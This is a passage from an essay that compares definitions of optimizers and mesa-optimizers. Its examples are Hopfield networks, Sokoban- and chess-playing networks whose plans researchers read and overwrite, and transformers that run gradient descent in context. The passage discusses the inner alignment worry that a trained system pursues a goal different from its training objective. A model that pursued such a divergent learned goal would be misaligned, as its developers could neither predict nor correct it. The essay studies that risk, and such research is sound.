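During training, the same network is part of a system that does converge. The system also includes the computer, the training program and the labelled pictures, and its configuration space is the set of all possible weights. The training program measures error with a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, averaged over the pictures. A network that gives every label the same probability has a loss of 9.97 bits, and training reduces this towards zero.

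If someone adds random noise to the weights halfway through training, the loss jumps, then falls again as training continues. The weights will probably end up at different values than they would have without the noise. But the target set contains all the weights that give a low loss, so training still reaches it, just as the ball can be pushed into a different hollow and still be in the same valley.

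Here too, some changes put the network outside the basin. Training won't recover if the weights are made so large that the calculations overflow. It also gets stuck if every weight and added constant is set to zero in a simple network whose units output zero when their input is zero. The slope of the loss is then zero for every weight. Only the constants added to the final scores can still change, and these are the same for every picture, so the loss stays at about 9.97 bits.

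The target is a low loss on the training pictures, which does not guarantee correct labels for new ones. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, mentions that deep networks can fit randomly labelled data perfectly. Training on such data would reach the target set but produce a classifier no better than guessing on new pictures. Training is also easy to retarget. If someone swaps the labels "cat" and "dog" throughout the training data, it converges just as well on a network that labels each animal as the other.

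Once the engineers stop training the classifier, nothing repairs its weights. Adding noise to them then makes the classifier worse, though the same noise would have done no lasting harm during training.

### What each definition counts

Under the internal-search definition, an optimizer is either an algorithm or a whole network. The learning algorithm is one optimizer, and a network that planned would be a second, but the classifier is not an optimizer. A network that ran ten separate searches would still be a single mesa-optimizer, because the term applies to the whole network.

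This rule is easy to apply, but the result depends on what counts as one network. Suppose three networks each run a search and a program averages their outputs. An engineer could rewrite them as one larger network in which all the connections between the three parts have a weight of zero. The larger network would compute the same thing, but the number of mesa-optimizers would fall from three to one, even though there would still be three objectives to find and check.

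The robust-convergence definition applies to systems, and an analyst can draw a system's boundaries in many ways. If the classifier had 50 layers and someone scrambled one, then continued training it with the other 49 fixed, the loss would probably fall again. Each layer could therefore count as an optimizing system, with the rest of the network as its surroundings. So could each of the more than a quadrillion combinations of layers. Flint's essay offers no rule for choosing among them.

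A commenter under the essay suggested crediting a part with solving a task if adding it to its surroundings turns them into an optimizing system for the task's target. Even a frozen classifier can pass this test. In a recycling plant, a robot arm might use the classifier's labels to put bottles and cans in the right bins, and to move them back if someone mixed them up. Without the classifier, the plant would stop converging on sorted rubbish. But it would also stop without the arm or the electricity supply, which is the same problem as with the liver. The commenter acknowledged that the test was too broad, because an accounting program and the person using it form an optimizing system for correct accounts.

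The improbability definition measures the amount of optimization but doesn't determine the number of optimizers. Suppose the first half of the classifier narrows the 1,000 labels to 100 kinds of dog, contributing 3.32 bits, and the second half picks the right one, contributing 6.64. An analyst could also divide the total of 9.97 bits among ten stages or credit it all to the training program, and the total gives no reason to prefer any of these descriptions.

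### A network with one memory

The values in a classifier travel in one direction, from the picture to the label. In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, the physicist John Hopfield (1982) described a network whose units feed back into one another, so it keeps changing after it receives its input. Its memories are attractors, so when the network is given part of a stored pattern, or a damaged version, it tends to restore the whole pattern. Hopfield compared it to a particle moving with friction in a landscape with two low points, which is almost the same as Flint's ball.

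For example, a network of four units, each with the value 1 or −1, can store the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1). The weight between two units is the product of their values in the pattern, so it is 1 if they match and −1 if they differ. No unit is connected to itself. The units update one at a time. Each multiplies every other unit's value by the weight between them, adds up the results, and becomes 1 if the total is positive or −1 if it is negative.

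Now flip the first unit, which gives (−1, 1, −1, −1). The input to that unit is

(1 × 1) + (−1 × −1) + (−1 × −1) = 3.

This is positive, so the unit returns to 1. The inputs to the other units are 1, −1 and −1, which match their current values. Only the flipped unit changes, whichever unit updates first.

Hopfield also defined an energy for each state. With wᵢⱼ as the weight between units i and j, and xᵢ and xⱼ as their values, it is

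E = −Σ wᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ,

where the sum includes each pair of units once. In the stored pattern, all six pairs contribute −1, so the energy is −6. With the first unit flipped, its three pairs contribute +1 and the other three still contribute −1, so the energy is 0. The repair takes the energy from 0 to −6.

Dehghani (2026) gives the general proof in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*. When a unit with input h flips to match the sign of that input, the energy falls by 2|h|, which is 6 in the example. A network has finitely many states, so it must eventually stop changing. The proof requires each weight to be the same in both directions and the units to update one at a time.

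The four-unit network has 16 states in all:

| Units that match the stored pattern | Number of states | Energy | Where the network settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | −6 | The stored pattern |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | The stored pattern |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | Either the stored pattern or its mirror image |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | The mirror image |
| 0 | 1 | −6 | The mirror image |

The mirror image, (−1, −1, 1, 1), is also an attractor, though it was not stored. Reversing every unit leaves the product of each pair unchanged, so the two patterns have the same energy. The six states halfway between them can lead to either pattern, depending on which unit updates first. Five states always lead to the stored pattern, a narrowing of 2.3 bits, the same as for the block in the Game of Life. If the target set includes both attractors, all 16 states lead to one of the two, and the narrowing is 3 bits.

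Changing the update rule changes the basins, even if the weights stay the same. If all the units update at once, every unit flips in each of the six halfway states, so the network alternates between states such as (1, −1, 1, −1) and (−1, 1, −1, 1) for ever. It now settles only from the other 10 of its 16 states.

### Several memories

The weights for storing several patterns are the sum of the weights for storing each one. Hopfield stored five random patterns in networks of 30 units and started the networks from random states. About 85% of the runs ended in one of the five patterns or their mirror images, and 5% ended very close to one of these. The other 10% settled in states with no obvious meaning. If 85% of the roughly one billion possible states lead to these ten, the narrowing is about 26 bits.

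Some of the unwanted attractors are mixtures in which, for example, each unit takes the value it has in at least two of three memories. In a large network with random memories, such a mixture matches each memory at about 75% of the units, and Dehghani notes that it can be stable. *Learning About Learning* (2026), a physics teaching paper, calls attractors that nobody deliberately stored "hallucinations". The network settles into hallucinations and memories by the same process, so only the designer's intentions distinguish them.

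The number of patterns the network can store is also limited. Hopfield found that recall became poor beyond about 0.15 memories per unit, and later theory put the limit at 0.138 for random patterns in very large networks with this storage rule. At that limit, a network of 1,000 units can hold roughly 138 memories. Dehghani explains that beyond the limit the energy landscape still has plenty of low points, but they no longer correspond reliably to the stored patterns. An overloaded network would therefore still meet the robust-convergence definition, although it would be useless as a memory.

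A network with ten memories has at least 20 attractors, counting the mirror images. An analyst could treat each attractor as a separate target set and count at least 20 optimizing systems, or put them all in one target set and count one system, as Flint does for a valley with several hollows.

The second count seems better, because the attractors don't correspond to separate parts of the network. Every weight combines contributions from all the memories, and Dehghani points out that a basin belongs to the whole coupled system, not to any one neuron. Even in the four-unit network, reversing the sign of one of the six connections leaves both attractors in place, though their energy rises from −6 to −4. The network also settles into only one attractor at a time. Attractors are places where the network could end up, so their number is weak evidence of how many things inside it are optimizing.

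That number can also change when nobody has added or removed a memory. In one modern version of Hopfield's network, which Dehghani describes, the state is a list of ordinary numbers and each new state is a weighted average of the memories. A setting called β controls how strongly the average favours the memories most similar to the present state. If the state is a single number x and the two memories are 1 and −1, the update is

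new x = tanh(βx),

where tanh is a function that squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1. With β at 2, the network settles near 0.96 or −0.96, depending on which side of zero it starts. With β at 0.5, it always settles at 0, the average of the two memories.

*Stochastic Thermodynamics of Associative Memory* (2026) reports a similar effect in networks whose units interact in groups of more than two. These networks have an additional attractor that resembles none of the memories. Its size depends strongly on the temperature (the amount of randomness in the updates), and it disappears as the temperature approaches zero.

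If each attractor counts as an optimizer, a system sometimes has no definite number of optimizers. Pham studied diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. In a small test case, the training data were points on a circle. With two training points, the model formed a separate basin around each. With about nine, attractors appeared at points that were not in the data. With 1,000, the low-energy states formed a continuous ring, which has no separate attractors to count.

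### Whether the energy is an objective

The internal-search definition requires an objective function that the system explicitly represents. A Hopfield network's energy gives every state a score, and the network moves towards states with lower scores. The weights that determine the energy are also physically part of the network.

But no part of the network calculates the energy. Each unit only adds up its own inputs, and the energy is used in the proof that the network will settle. Similarly, a ball loses height as it rolls downhill without containing a representation of its height.

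There is also a reasonable argument that these networks do search. The input to a unit is half the difference between the energy with that unit at −1 and the energy with it at 1, so each update is equivalent to comparing the two energies and choosing the state with the lower one. The update rule that Dehghani gives for dense associative memories, a later family, makes this comparison explicitly. A definition of search loose enough to include gradient descent would have difficulty excluding these networks.

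People have also used the energy to encode their own objectives. In 1985, Hopfield and David Tank chose the weights of a network so that its energy represented the length of a salesman's route through a set of cities, plus penalties for invalid routes, such as being in two cities at once. The network then settled towards short routes, though it could get stuck at one that wasn't the shortest. The designers arguably put an objective into the weights. Yet the units work in much the same way as those of a memory network, whose energy is a by-product of storing patterns, so someone who saw only the units at work could not tell which network's energy had been chosen as a goal.

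A better test is whether the network behaves the same way without an energy function. Hopfield also ran 30-unit networks with random weights that differed in the two directions between each pair of units, so the proof no longer applied. Most often the network still settled, though some runs ended in a cycle or wandered within a small region. In one such network, all 50 runs reached one of two or three end states.

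In *Pseudo-likelihood produces associative memories able to generalize, even for asymmetric couplings* (2025), D'Amico, Bocchi and colleagues trained networks of this kind instead of using random weights. They treated each unit as a small classifier that learns to predict its own value from those of all the other units. When the training set was small, the stored patterns became attractors with larger basins than any classical storage rule produces. With more examples from structured data, such as handwritten digits and proteins, the network also formed attractors correlated with examples it had never seen. Connecting these classifiers in a loop produces a network that converges without the usual energy function, although a single one, like the image classifier, does not converge on anything.

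Changing a weight in the four-unit network can make the energy formula inapplicable without changing the network's behavior. Suppose the weight from the second unit to the first rises from 1 to 1.5, while the weight in the other direction stays at 1. None of the inputs changes sign in any of the 16 states, so the network behaves exactly as before. But the formula needs a single weight for each pair of units, and this pair now has two different weights. Someone who inferred the objective from the weights would conclude that the network no longer had that objective.

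The old energy would still fall every time a unit flipped, but it would now exist only as a formula in the analyst's notes. In any deterministic system that settles, the number of steps left until it settles also falls. Finding a falling quantity is therefore almost as easy as giving a brick the objective of doing whatever it does. On a strict reading of "represented", a Hopfield network contains stored patterns but no objective, so it is not an optimizer under the internal-search definition.

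Pham likewise argues that having basins of attraction makes something an associative memory, whether or not it has an energy function. This is close to Flint's approach, and it means reading the weights may not be enough to find out where a network will settle. One of Pham's tests used language models that generate text by repeatedly revising a whole sequence of words. Pham replaced some words with random ones and measured how often the models restored the originals. As the training set grew, the models became worse at restoring sentences they had trained on and better at restoring new ones, until they did equally well on both.

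## Networks trained to play Sokoban and chess

Unlike classifying an input or recalling a stored pattern, playing a game of many moves can require planning, because a move that looks good now can ruin the position later. Training might therefore favour a network that looks ahead. Several groups have studied networks that play such games without a separate planning program, to find out whether training had produced a planner inside them.

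### Sokoban without a planner

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small warehouse onto marked squares called targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. The usual research levels have four boxes and four targets in a room of 8 by 8 squares, and the walls are in different places in each level.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network on these levels by reinforcement learning. "Model-free" means that the network had no built-in model of the game's rules and no algorithm for planning with one. The network is recurrent, so it keeps a memory from one move to the next. This memory is laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square. The network updates it before each move by running all three of its layers three times.

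The best version solved 99% of ordinary test levels, and its success rate fell by only 3.5% when the levels had seven boxes instead of four. On harder levels, its success rate rose by about 5% when the researchers made it stand still for a few steps at the start, which gave it more time to compute on the same board. A recurrent network without the board-shaped memory did not improve with the extra time.

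Guez and colleagues took results like these as signs of planning, which they deliberately defined by its effects. They asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that had learned to emulate a planner almost perfectly. The internal-search definition might exclude it, because the network could have learned the planner's answers without its method. Applying that definition requires examining the network's internal computation.

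### Reading and changing the plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes to study an agent trained to play Sokoban. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's activations, the numbers its units produce while it runs. For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if ever. Another predicted the side from which the agent would next step onto the square. Each probe had only 160 adjustable numbers, yet both did far better than probes given the board instead of the activations, so the network must have been doing most of the predicting.

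The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Sometimes a route ran into an obstacle and a longer one replaced it. When the researchers kept the agent still for five steps, the arrows matched its later moves increasingly well.

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and the agent normally took the short one. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

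| Route changed | First layer | Second layer | Third layer | Range with random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% | 27.8% to 33.7% |
| A box's | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 4.1% to 31.5% |

In most cases, then, the agent carried out the plan the researchers had written into its memory, but these were simple levels made for the purpose. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on difficult standard levels. Their probe predicted over 90% of box moves as far as 50 steps ahead. Changing the plan for a box changed its next move as intended 49.3% of the time, or 82.5% if any one of the three other directions counted. For the agent's own route, the figures were only 7.1% and 20.7%.

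The two sets of results for the agent's route probably differ because of the levels. In a later paper, Taufeeque and colleagues explained that the plan for the agent's movements matters only when the agent isn't pushing a box. In Bush and colleagues' levels, the agent had to walk to another part of the board before it could reach any box.

### Walking in circles

The trained agent sometimes walks in a small circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. The 2024 paper found that most of these circles begin in the first five steps of a level, when a mistake is most likely to make the level unsolvable. During a circle, the accuracy of the plan the probe read from the network improved by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 at matching times outside circles.

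When the researchers made the agent stand still for six steps first, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. They also replaced circles with the same number of steps standing still, and in at least 60% of levels the agent then made the same moves as it had after circling for at least 30 steps. Most circles seem to give the network time to finish its plan. The extra time helped most on levels where a greedy start made the level unsolvable. On levels that the network solved only when given six extra steps, it otherwise pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

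### Whether the network compares plans

A plan alone doesn't satisfy the internal-search definition, because a network could produce a single plan without comparing alternatives. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore defined search in 2024 as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating them, and selecting the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search. They had trained a probe to find the value of each plan, but it failed. The extra time the network needed for a level was also unrelated to the number of positions examined by A*, a standard search algorithm.

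The later paper, from the same group, reached the opposite conclusion by examining individual parts of the memory instead of relying on probes. The memory has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square. The researchers identified 59 as path channels. In the simplest of these, a high number on a square means that a box or the agent will leave it in a particular direction. Removing the long-term information from the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%.

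The network's weights also let it choose between routes. In one level, a box could reach its target equally well by going down then right or right then down. Both routes appeared in the network's memory at first. The channels for different directions suppress one another on the same square, so the slightly stronger route soon eliminated the other. When the researchers removed the weights that cause this suppression, both routes stayed.

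The network discards bad routes by a related process. A wall produces negative numbers in the path channels, and these spread back along the route that led there until another route can replace it. In one level, the researchers changed the negative numbers at a wall to positive ones, and the network planned a route through the wall. In a test on 512 levels, the same change stopped the network from discarding the route in 85.1% of cases for long-term plans and 48.9% for short-term ones. They also found path channels and mechanisms for extending and choosing routes in four other networks they had trained separately.

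This is good evidence that the network compares alternatives, and it may explain why the first attempt didn't detect the comparison. A* examines positions one after another, while the network extends many routes at once, one square at a time, so there is no reason to expect the puzzles that are hard for A* to be hard for the network. The probe for value was designed to find a single number describing a whole plan, but the network's scores are spread over the squares of each route.

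The comparison is still limited. The network chooses between stretches of route and doesn't seem to produce two complete solutions and score them. The researchers also couldn't explain how it decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan.

### An objective that leaves out length

The definition also requires an explicit objective. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the numbers in the path channels work somewhat like one, since targets raise them, obstacles lower them, and the network usually picks the route with the higher numbers. But the training reward also included a penalty of 0.1 for every step, and the numbers don't measure a route's length.

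They tested this on a level with one route of 13 steps and another of 7. They wrote both routes into the network's memory, each with two squares missing. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter. In ordinary play, the network usually picks short routes because they are the first to connect a box to a target, and the first complete route suppresses the others.

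The paper concludes that this network is a mesa-optimizer that acts as an agent, and that the existence of such systems is no longer in question. That is right on the looser reading of "explicit objective" discussed for the square-root program. The claim is weaker on the stricter reading, which requires a function that can score any option, because the network scores routes only while it is building them. Part of its preference is also encoded in the timing, so someone who read only the scores would conclude that the network is indifferent to length, even though it often takes the shorter route.

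### Looking ahead in chess

Chess offers a less artificial test because enthusiasts had already built a very strong network for their own purposes. The engine Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with a program that searches possible continuations. That program meets the internal-search definition by design. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search program and studied the network alone. Their version takes a single position, passes it once through 15 layers, and gives a probability for every legal move. Even without the search program, it is rated over 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

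The network runs no planner when it plays alone, but in training it learned to match the results of searches that an earlier version of the engine ran. It therefore resembles the imitator that Guez and colleagues imagined, and it could have learned to recognize good moves without learning to look ahead.

Jenner and colleagues used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. In one, White moves a knight to the square g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, counting both players' moves. If the network chooses the knight move because of the checkmate that follows, information about h4 should matter to its choice.

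They tested this by activation patching, which replaces some of a network's activations with those from a slightly different input. They changed one detail of the position, such as where a piece stood, ran the network on the altered position, and copied the activations for one square into its run on the original. In the tenth layer, doing this for the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the other 61 squares, which exclude the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the most influential reduced the log odds by an average of only 0.55.

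They also found a part of the twelfth layer that often carries information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. Blocking this single connection, out of about 1.5 million similar ones, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A probe based on this finding predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

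The puzzles were unusually tactical, and the network had solved them all, so these figures don't show how often it looks ahead in an ordinary game. Jenner and colleagues also studied only one line of play in each puzzle. They noted that they had not tested whether the network compares different lines, which they would call search.

### Longer lines and rival moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The fifth move mattered in most of the puzzle types studied, though by very different amounts. The probe's accuracy for the seventh move was low, but better than on a random network, and the seventh seemed close to the limit of the network's look-ahead. Some of the same parts of the network handled the third, fifth and seventh moves, so the network probably learned a method that works at several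 distances.

Cruz also selected 609 positions in which the network gave two first moves a probability of about one half each. Disrupting the information about the first move of one line made the other line more likely. Disrupting the square where the *third* move of one line would land often had the same effect, as we would expect if the network weighs the later consequences of both moves.

An ordinary chess search depends on finding the opponent's best reply, but this evidence has a gap where those replies are concerned. Patching the squares of the opponent's moves, the second and fourth, had no significant direct effect in any type of puzzle, although probes could recover some information about them. Jenner and colleagues suggested that the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to need much attention, since the opponent often just takes a sacrificed piece. Cruz acknowledged that the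 results could come from true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

### Solutions that the network discards

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) suggests that look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. The researchers worked out which move the same chess network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, stopping at an intermediate layer would have given the correct move, but the final output was a different one. Nearly half of these discarded solutions led to checkmate. For comparison, the network solved 23,601 puzzles by similar criteria.

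The network still looked ahead in these positions. All three kinds of evidence that Jenner and colleagues had found were present, though with somewhat smaller effects. But 87.3% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues found that the later layers give more weight to safe features of a position and less to aggressive ones. When they adjusted the activations to counteract this, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong.

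This caution usually helps. In the researchers' tournament, a player that used the network's preferences after layer 11 was rated 1,117, while the full network was rated 2,268. In sacrificial positions, however, the caution overrides a correct calculation.

The network has a second output, which estimates who will win from a given position. In 97.0% of the discarded cases, this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose, so a program that tried both moves and compared the estimates would nearly always have found the right one. The network therefore contains a good measure of success but doesn't reliably use it to choose moves.

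The table compares both networks with the requirements of the internal-search definition.

| Requirement | Sokoban network | Chess network |
|---|---|---|
| Represents future moves | Yes, up to about 50 steps ahead | Yes, clearly for the third move and weakly for the seventh |
| Compares alternatives | Yes, between stretches of route | Probably, where two moves are about equally good |
| Chooses by an explicit objective | Partly, because the scores leave out length | Not shown, and its own estimate of success often disagrees with its mistakes |

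I would count the Sokoban network as an optimizer under this definition and leave the chess network undecided.

The improbability definition ignores these distinctions, because a winning move scores the same whether the network looked ahead or recognized a familiar pattern.

### Moving a box

Under the robust-convergence definition, the system is the network together with its game. Suppose an empty 8 by 8 room contains one box and a target away from the walls. A box against a wall can only slide along it, so the box can reach the target from the 36 inner squares but not from the 28 at the edge. A perfect player narrows 36 possible box positions to one, a reduction of log₂ 36, or about 5.2 bits. The player can still finish if someone moves the box to another inner square during play, but not if someone puts it in a corner.

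The trained network should recover from a moved box in many levels, since it receives the current board at every step and was trained on 900,000 different levels. Bush and colleagues give examples of the network changing its plan when walls appeared or disappeared during play. Their interventions also test robustness, because after a successful one, the agent took a different route and still solved the level.

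The plan tends to recover as well. In the 2024 experiments, the researchers could keep the network on a poor plan by repeatedly changing its memory. When they stopped, it usually formed a better plan and followed it. Changing the memory disturbs the system's inner state, just as overwriting the estimate does in the square-root program.

The basin also has edges that the rules don't create. On square levels with one long zigzag path, the network succeeded up to 15 by 15 squares but failed at 16 by 16 and above, however much extra time it had. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the numbers in the path channels faded as routes grew longer. Multiplying certain weights by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags of up to 25 by 25. When a misplaced box has made a level unsolvable, the agent walks in circles until time runs out.

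The chess network recovers differently, by computing each move afresh from the current board. Later steps within its single pass don't reliably make up for a patched activation. The disturbances come from its opponent. Against weak players, the network and the board should tend towards positions in which the network has won, but a much stronger engine would usually prevent this. How far the network and the board count as an optimizing system therefore depends on the opponent.

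### A network with only reflexes

A policy of simple reflexes can pass the same test. In the empty room, the rule "walk to the side of the box opposite the target and push", applied first horizontally and then vertically, succeeds from all 36 inner squares. It scores the same 5.2 bits as a perfect planner without comparing any routes.

While preparing their levels, Guez and colleagues trained a network that was close to a reflex policy. It had one recurrent layer, which ran once per move, and it lost its memory after every step, so it couldn't build up a plan over time. They then made a set of medium-difficulty levels from the ones this network failed to solve in ten attempts. The table adds two larger networks tested in the 2024 paper, the recurrent network and a ResNet, which is a deep network with no memory between moves.

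| Network | Ordinary levels solved | Medium levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, memory erased at every step | About 95% | None in ten attempts, by construction |
| ResNet | 97.9% | 59.4% |
| Recurrent network with three layers | 99.3% | 76.6% |

On ordinary levels, an observer would have trouble telling these networks apart. All three tend to get the boxes onto the targets from many starting positions, so each forms an optimizing system together with its game. On medium levels they differ, but only in the size of their basins of attraction.

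A network without memory could still search, because a deep network can do many steps of computation in one pass. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a ResNet. The large recurrent network is unlikely to be a table of stored answers, because it has only 1.29 million parameters. Four boxes and a player fit into an empty 8 by 8 room in about 38 million ways, and the network must also handle every arrangement of walls.

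### Whether reflexes should count

In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow*, Barnett objected that a definition requiring search excludes the key-collecting network, which is closer to a pure reflex policy than any of these networks. A Sokoban player with only reflexes raises the same problem. If every target in training were next to a wall, the player might learn to push boxes to walls, and it could still do so competently in levels where the targets were elsewhere.

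Vladimir Mikulik, a co-author of *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), sympathized with the complaint. Mikulik replied that the term "mesa-optimizer" had combined the idea that a system optimizes with the idea that its goal differs from the criterion by which training selected it. The second idea mattered more to Mikulik, and it is compatible with nearly any account of goals, including one that attributes goals only because they help to predict behaviour. Mikulik wanted a term that referred directly to this difference, and "the inner alignment problem" came close but didn't seem specific enough.

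Another participant in the discussion described the risk without using the word "optimizer", saying that a system's capabilities might carry over to new situations when its objective does not. They thought it unnecessary to explain *all* of a system's behaviour as optimization for the wrong goal. This describes the danger from the reflex player well, but it doesn't specify what an engineer should look for inside the player. Others pointed out that solutions often depend on how "optimizer" is defined.

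In the Sokoban studies, researchers could read the larger network's plan many steps before it acted, replace the plan, and find out that the network's scores did not account for the length of a route. A player with only reflexes, however, may have no stored plan to read, so researchers would have to infer its goal from what it did on many different boards. Demski had noted this difficulty in *Selection vs Control*, writing that a controller need not represent its utility explicitly.

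His later terms, mesa-search and mesa-control, apply the distinction between selection and control to trained networks. They led to a disagreement about whether a very capable network would have to search. One side thought that learning, at least, would be hard without search. The other replied that humans and networks trained to learn both do reasonably well without it, depending on how loosely one defines search. Results from Sokoban partly support both sides. A network with almost no opportunity to plan solved about 95% of ordinary levels, but the larger network's planning helps most on the levels that this network failed.

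The discussion also produced a case that the broader term should exclude. A system that only tries to answer the present question, without regard to what happens afterwards, doesn't seem to be steering anything, even if its answers are bad. The chess network gives one answer per position and keeps nothing for the next, but if someone plays its moves throughout a game, the network and that person together steer towards checkmate. The network seems to count as a controller only if someone uses its answers to play.

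Someone suggested the term "mesa-agent" for the broader class. Demski had previously used "agent" more narrowly, for something that searches internally to control something outside itself, and he worried that this definition might be too restrictive. The large Sokoban network fits the narrower definition well, because it chooses between routes in its memory in order to move boxes on the board.

Mesa-control seems the better term for asking whether a network might competently pursue the wrong thing, and mesa-search for asking whether anyone could find a plan or an objective inside it. All three Sokoban networks in the table fall under mesa-control, the broader class. The large recurrent network also falls under mesa-search, the ResNet probably does, and the network without a memory probably doesn't.

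## Language models in single passes, conversations and agent loops

The chess network steers a game only if someone plays its moves, and a language model similarly depends on its surroundings. In a single pass through the network, the model takes in a text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A separate program then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so even a short sentence takes many passes. An analyst can treat the system as one pass, a whole conversation, or an agent that edits files and sees the results, and the number of optimizers depends on that choice.

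### Gradient steps inside one pass

If a prompt lists a few English words with their French translations and ends with another English word, a language model will often translate that last word, even though the model's weights don't change. Researchers call this in-context learning. Most language models are transformers, networks whose attention layers let each position in a text use information from other positions. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that one simplified attention layer can learn from the examples in its input by performing a step of gradient descent.

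Suppose the input contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by the number 3. An ordinary learning program could fit the rule y = wx by reducing the squared error

L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where N is the number of examples. If w starts at 0, the slope of L is −5. One step of size 0.3 moves w to 1.5, so the program predicts 4.5 for the input 3. The right answer is 6.

An attention layer can get the same 4.5 without storing w anywhere. It multiplies the new input by each example's input, uses the products as weights, and adds up the examples' outputs:

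0.15 × (3 × 1) × 2 + 0.15 × (3 × 2) × 4 = 4.5.

The 0.15 is the step size divided by the number of examples. Two more layers of the same kind bring the prediction to 5.63 and then 5.91.

Von Oswald and colleagues then checked whether training finds this solution. They trained small transformers on regression problems, with a new random rule for each problem. After a correction for scale, the weights of a trained one-layer network matched the hand-built ones, and a network with the average of the two sets of weights performed equally well. The trained layer also failed in the same way as a gradient step when the inputs were larger than any in training. Deeper networks outperformed plain gradient descent because they had also learned to transform the inputs between steps.

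These networks were trained specifically to solve regression problems from examples. A follow-up by von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, used networks that only learned to predict the next item in a sequence, as language models do. Each sequence of numbers followed its own random rule, so memorizing earlier sequences didn't help. The early layers paired each item with the one before it, and later layers reduced the error

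L(Φ) = Σ ½‖sₜ₊₁ − Φsₜ‖²,

where sₜ is the item at position t and Φ is the network's estimate of the rule. The sum covers the part of the sequence seen so far. In a six-layer network with simplified attention, a formula with 16 numbers for each attention head (one of the units that make up a layer) could stand in for the 3,200 learned weights with almost no loss of accuracy.

The base objective is to predict well over all the training sequences, while the inner objective is to fit the sequence in front of the network. The two usually agree, but they diverged in a further test. The researchers gave the trained networks a list of unrelated regression examples, written as alternating inputs and outputs. The networks still paired every item with the one before it, so they also tried to predict each new input from the previous example's output. As a result, they learned the real rule more slowly,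 and their errors rose briefly before falling. This is a harmless, small-scale version of the mismatch Filan described for the controller.

The follow-up paper calls these networks mesa-optimizers, which is correct under the looser reading of "explicit objective" that also includes the square-root program. Identifiable weights determine what the network fits, although no layer calculates L.

By the robust-convergence definition, however, the hand-built version is not an optimizing system, because each layer adds a correction to the running prediction without checking the prediction itself. If someone changes the 4.5 to 10 after the first layer, later layers still add the remaining 1.5, so the prediction ends near 11.5 instead of 6. Gradient descent in a loop would recover from the change, as the square-root program does.

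### Whether large models do the same

It is much less clear that gradient descent explains in-context learning in large models. The hand-built layer proves that some set of transformer weights carries out gradient descent, but not that training on ordinary text produces such weights. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) draw this distinction in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*

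Their tests used LLaMa-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. Gradient descent on a whole batch of examples gives the same result in any order, but the model's answers changed noticeably when the researchers reordered the examples in its prompt. They also fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on the same examples and compared the ten words it then ranked as most likely with those from the original model given the examples in a prompt. These two lists overlapped less than the lists the original model produced with the examples in different orders. Fine-tuning also needed far more data. When sorting news stories by topic, the fine-tuned model reached 42% accuracy with 8 examples and 69% with 512. The prompted model's accuracy was comparable to the 69% with only a few examples.

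Another of their arguments is weaker. They calculated that the hand-built solution would need over 99.99% of the entries in certain weight matrices to be zero, and LLaMa's matrices have far fewer zeros than that. But von Oswald and colleagues had pointed out that only the products of pairs of matrices have to match their construction, and the product of two matrices without zeros can be mostly zeros.

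The evidence about order is better, but it rules out only an exact equivalence. A large model could run something like gradient descent in a few layers while other layers do something else. Shen and colleagues couldn't test every group of weights that might contain an inner learner, and they concluded that the equivalence was still an open hypothesis. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) also suggests a limited role for gradient descent. It proves that, under one condition on the data, a simple transformer trained to predict the next token learns to take one gradient step on a least-squares problem, but that in general it does not learn plain gradient descent.

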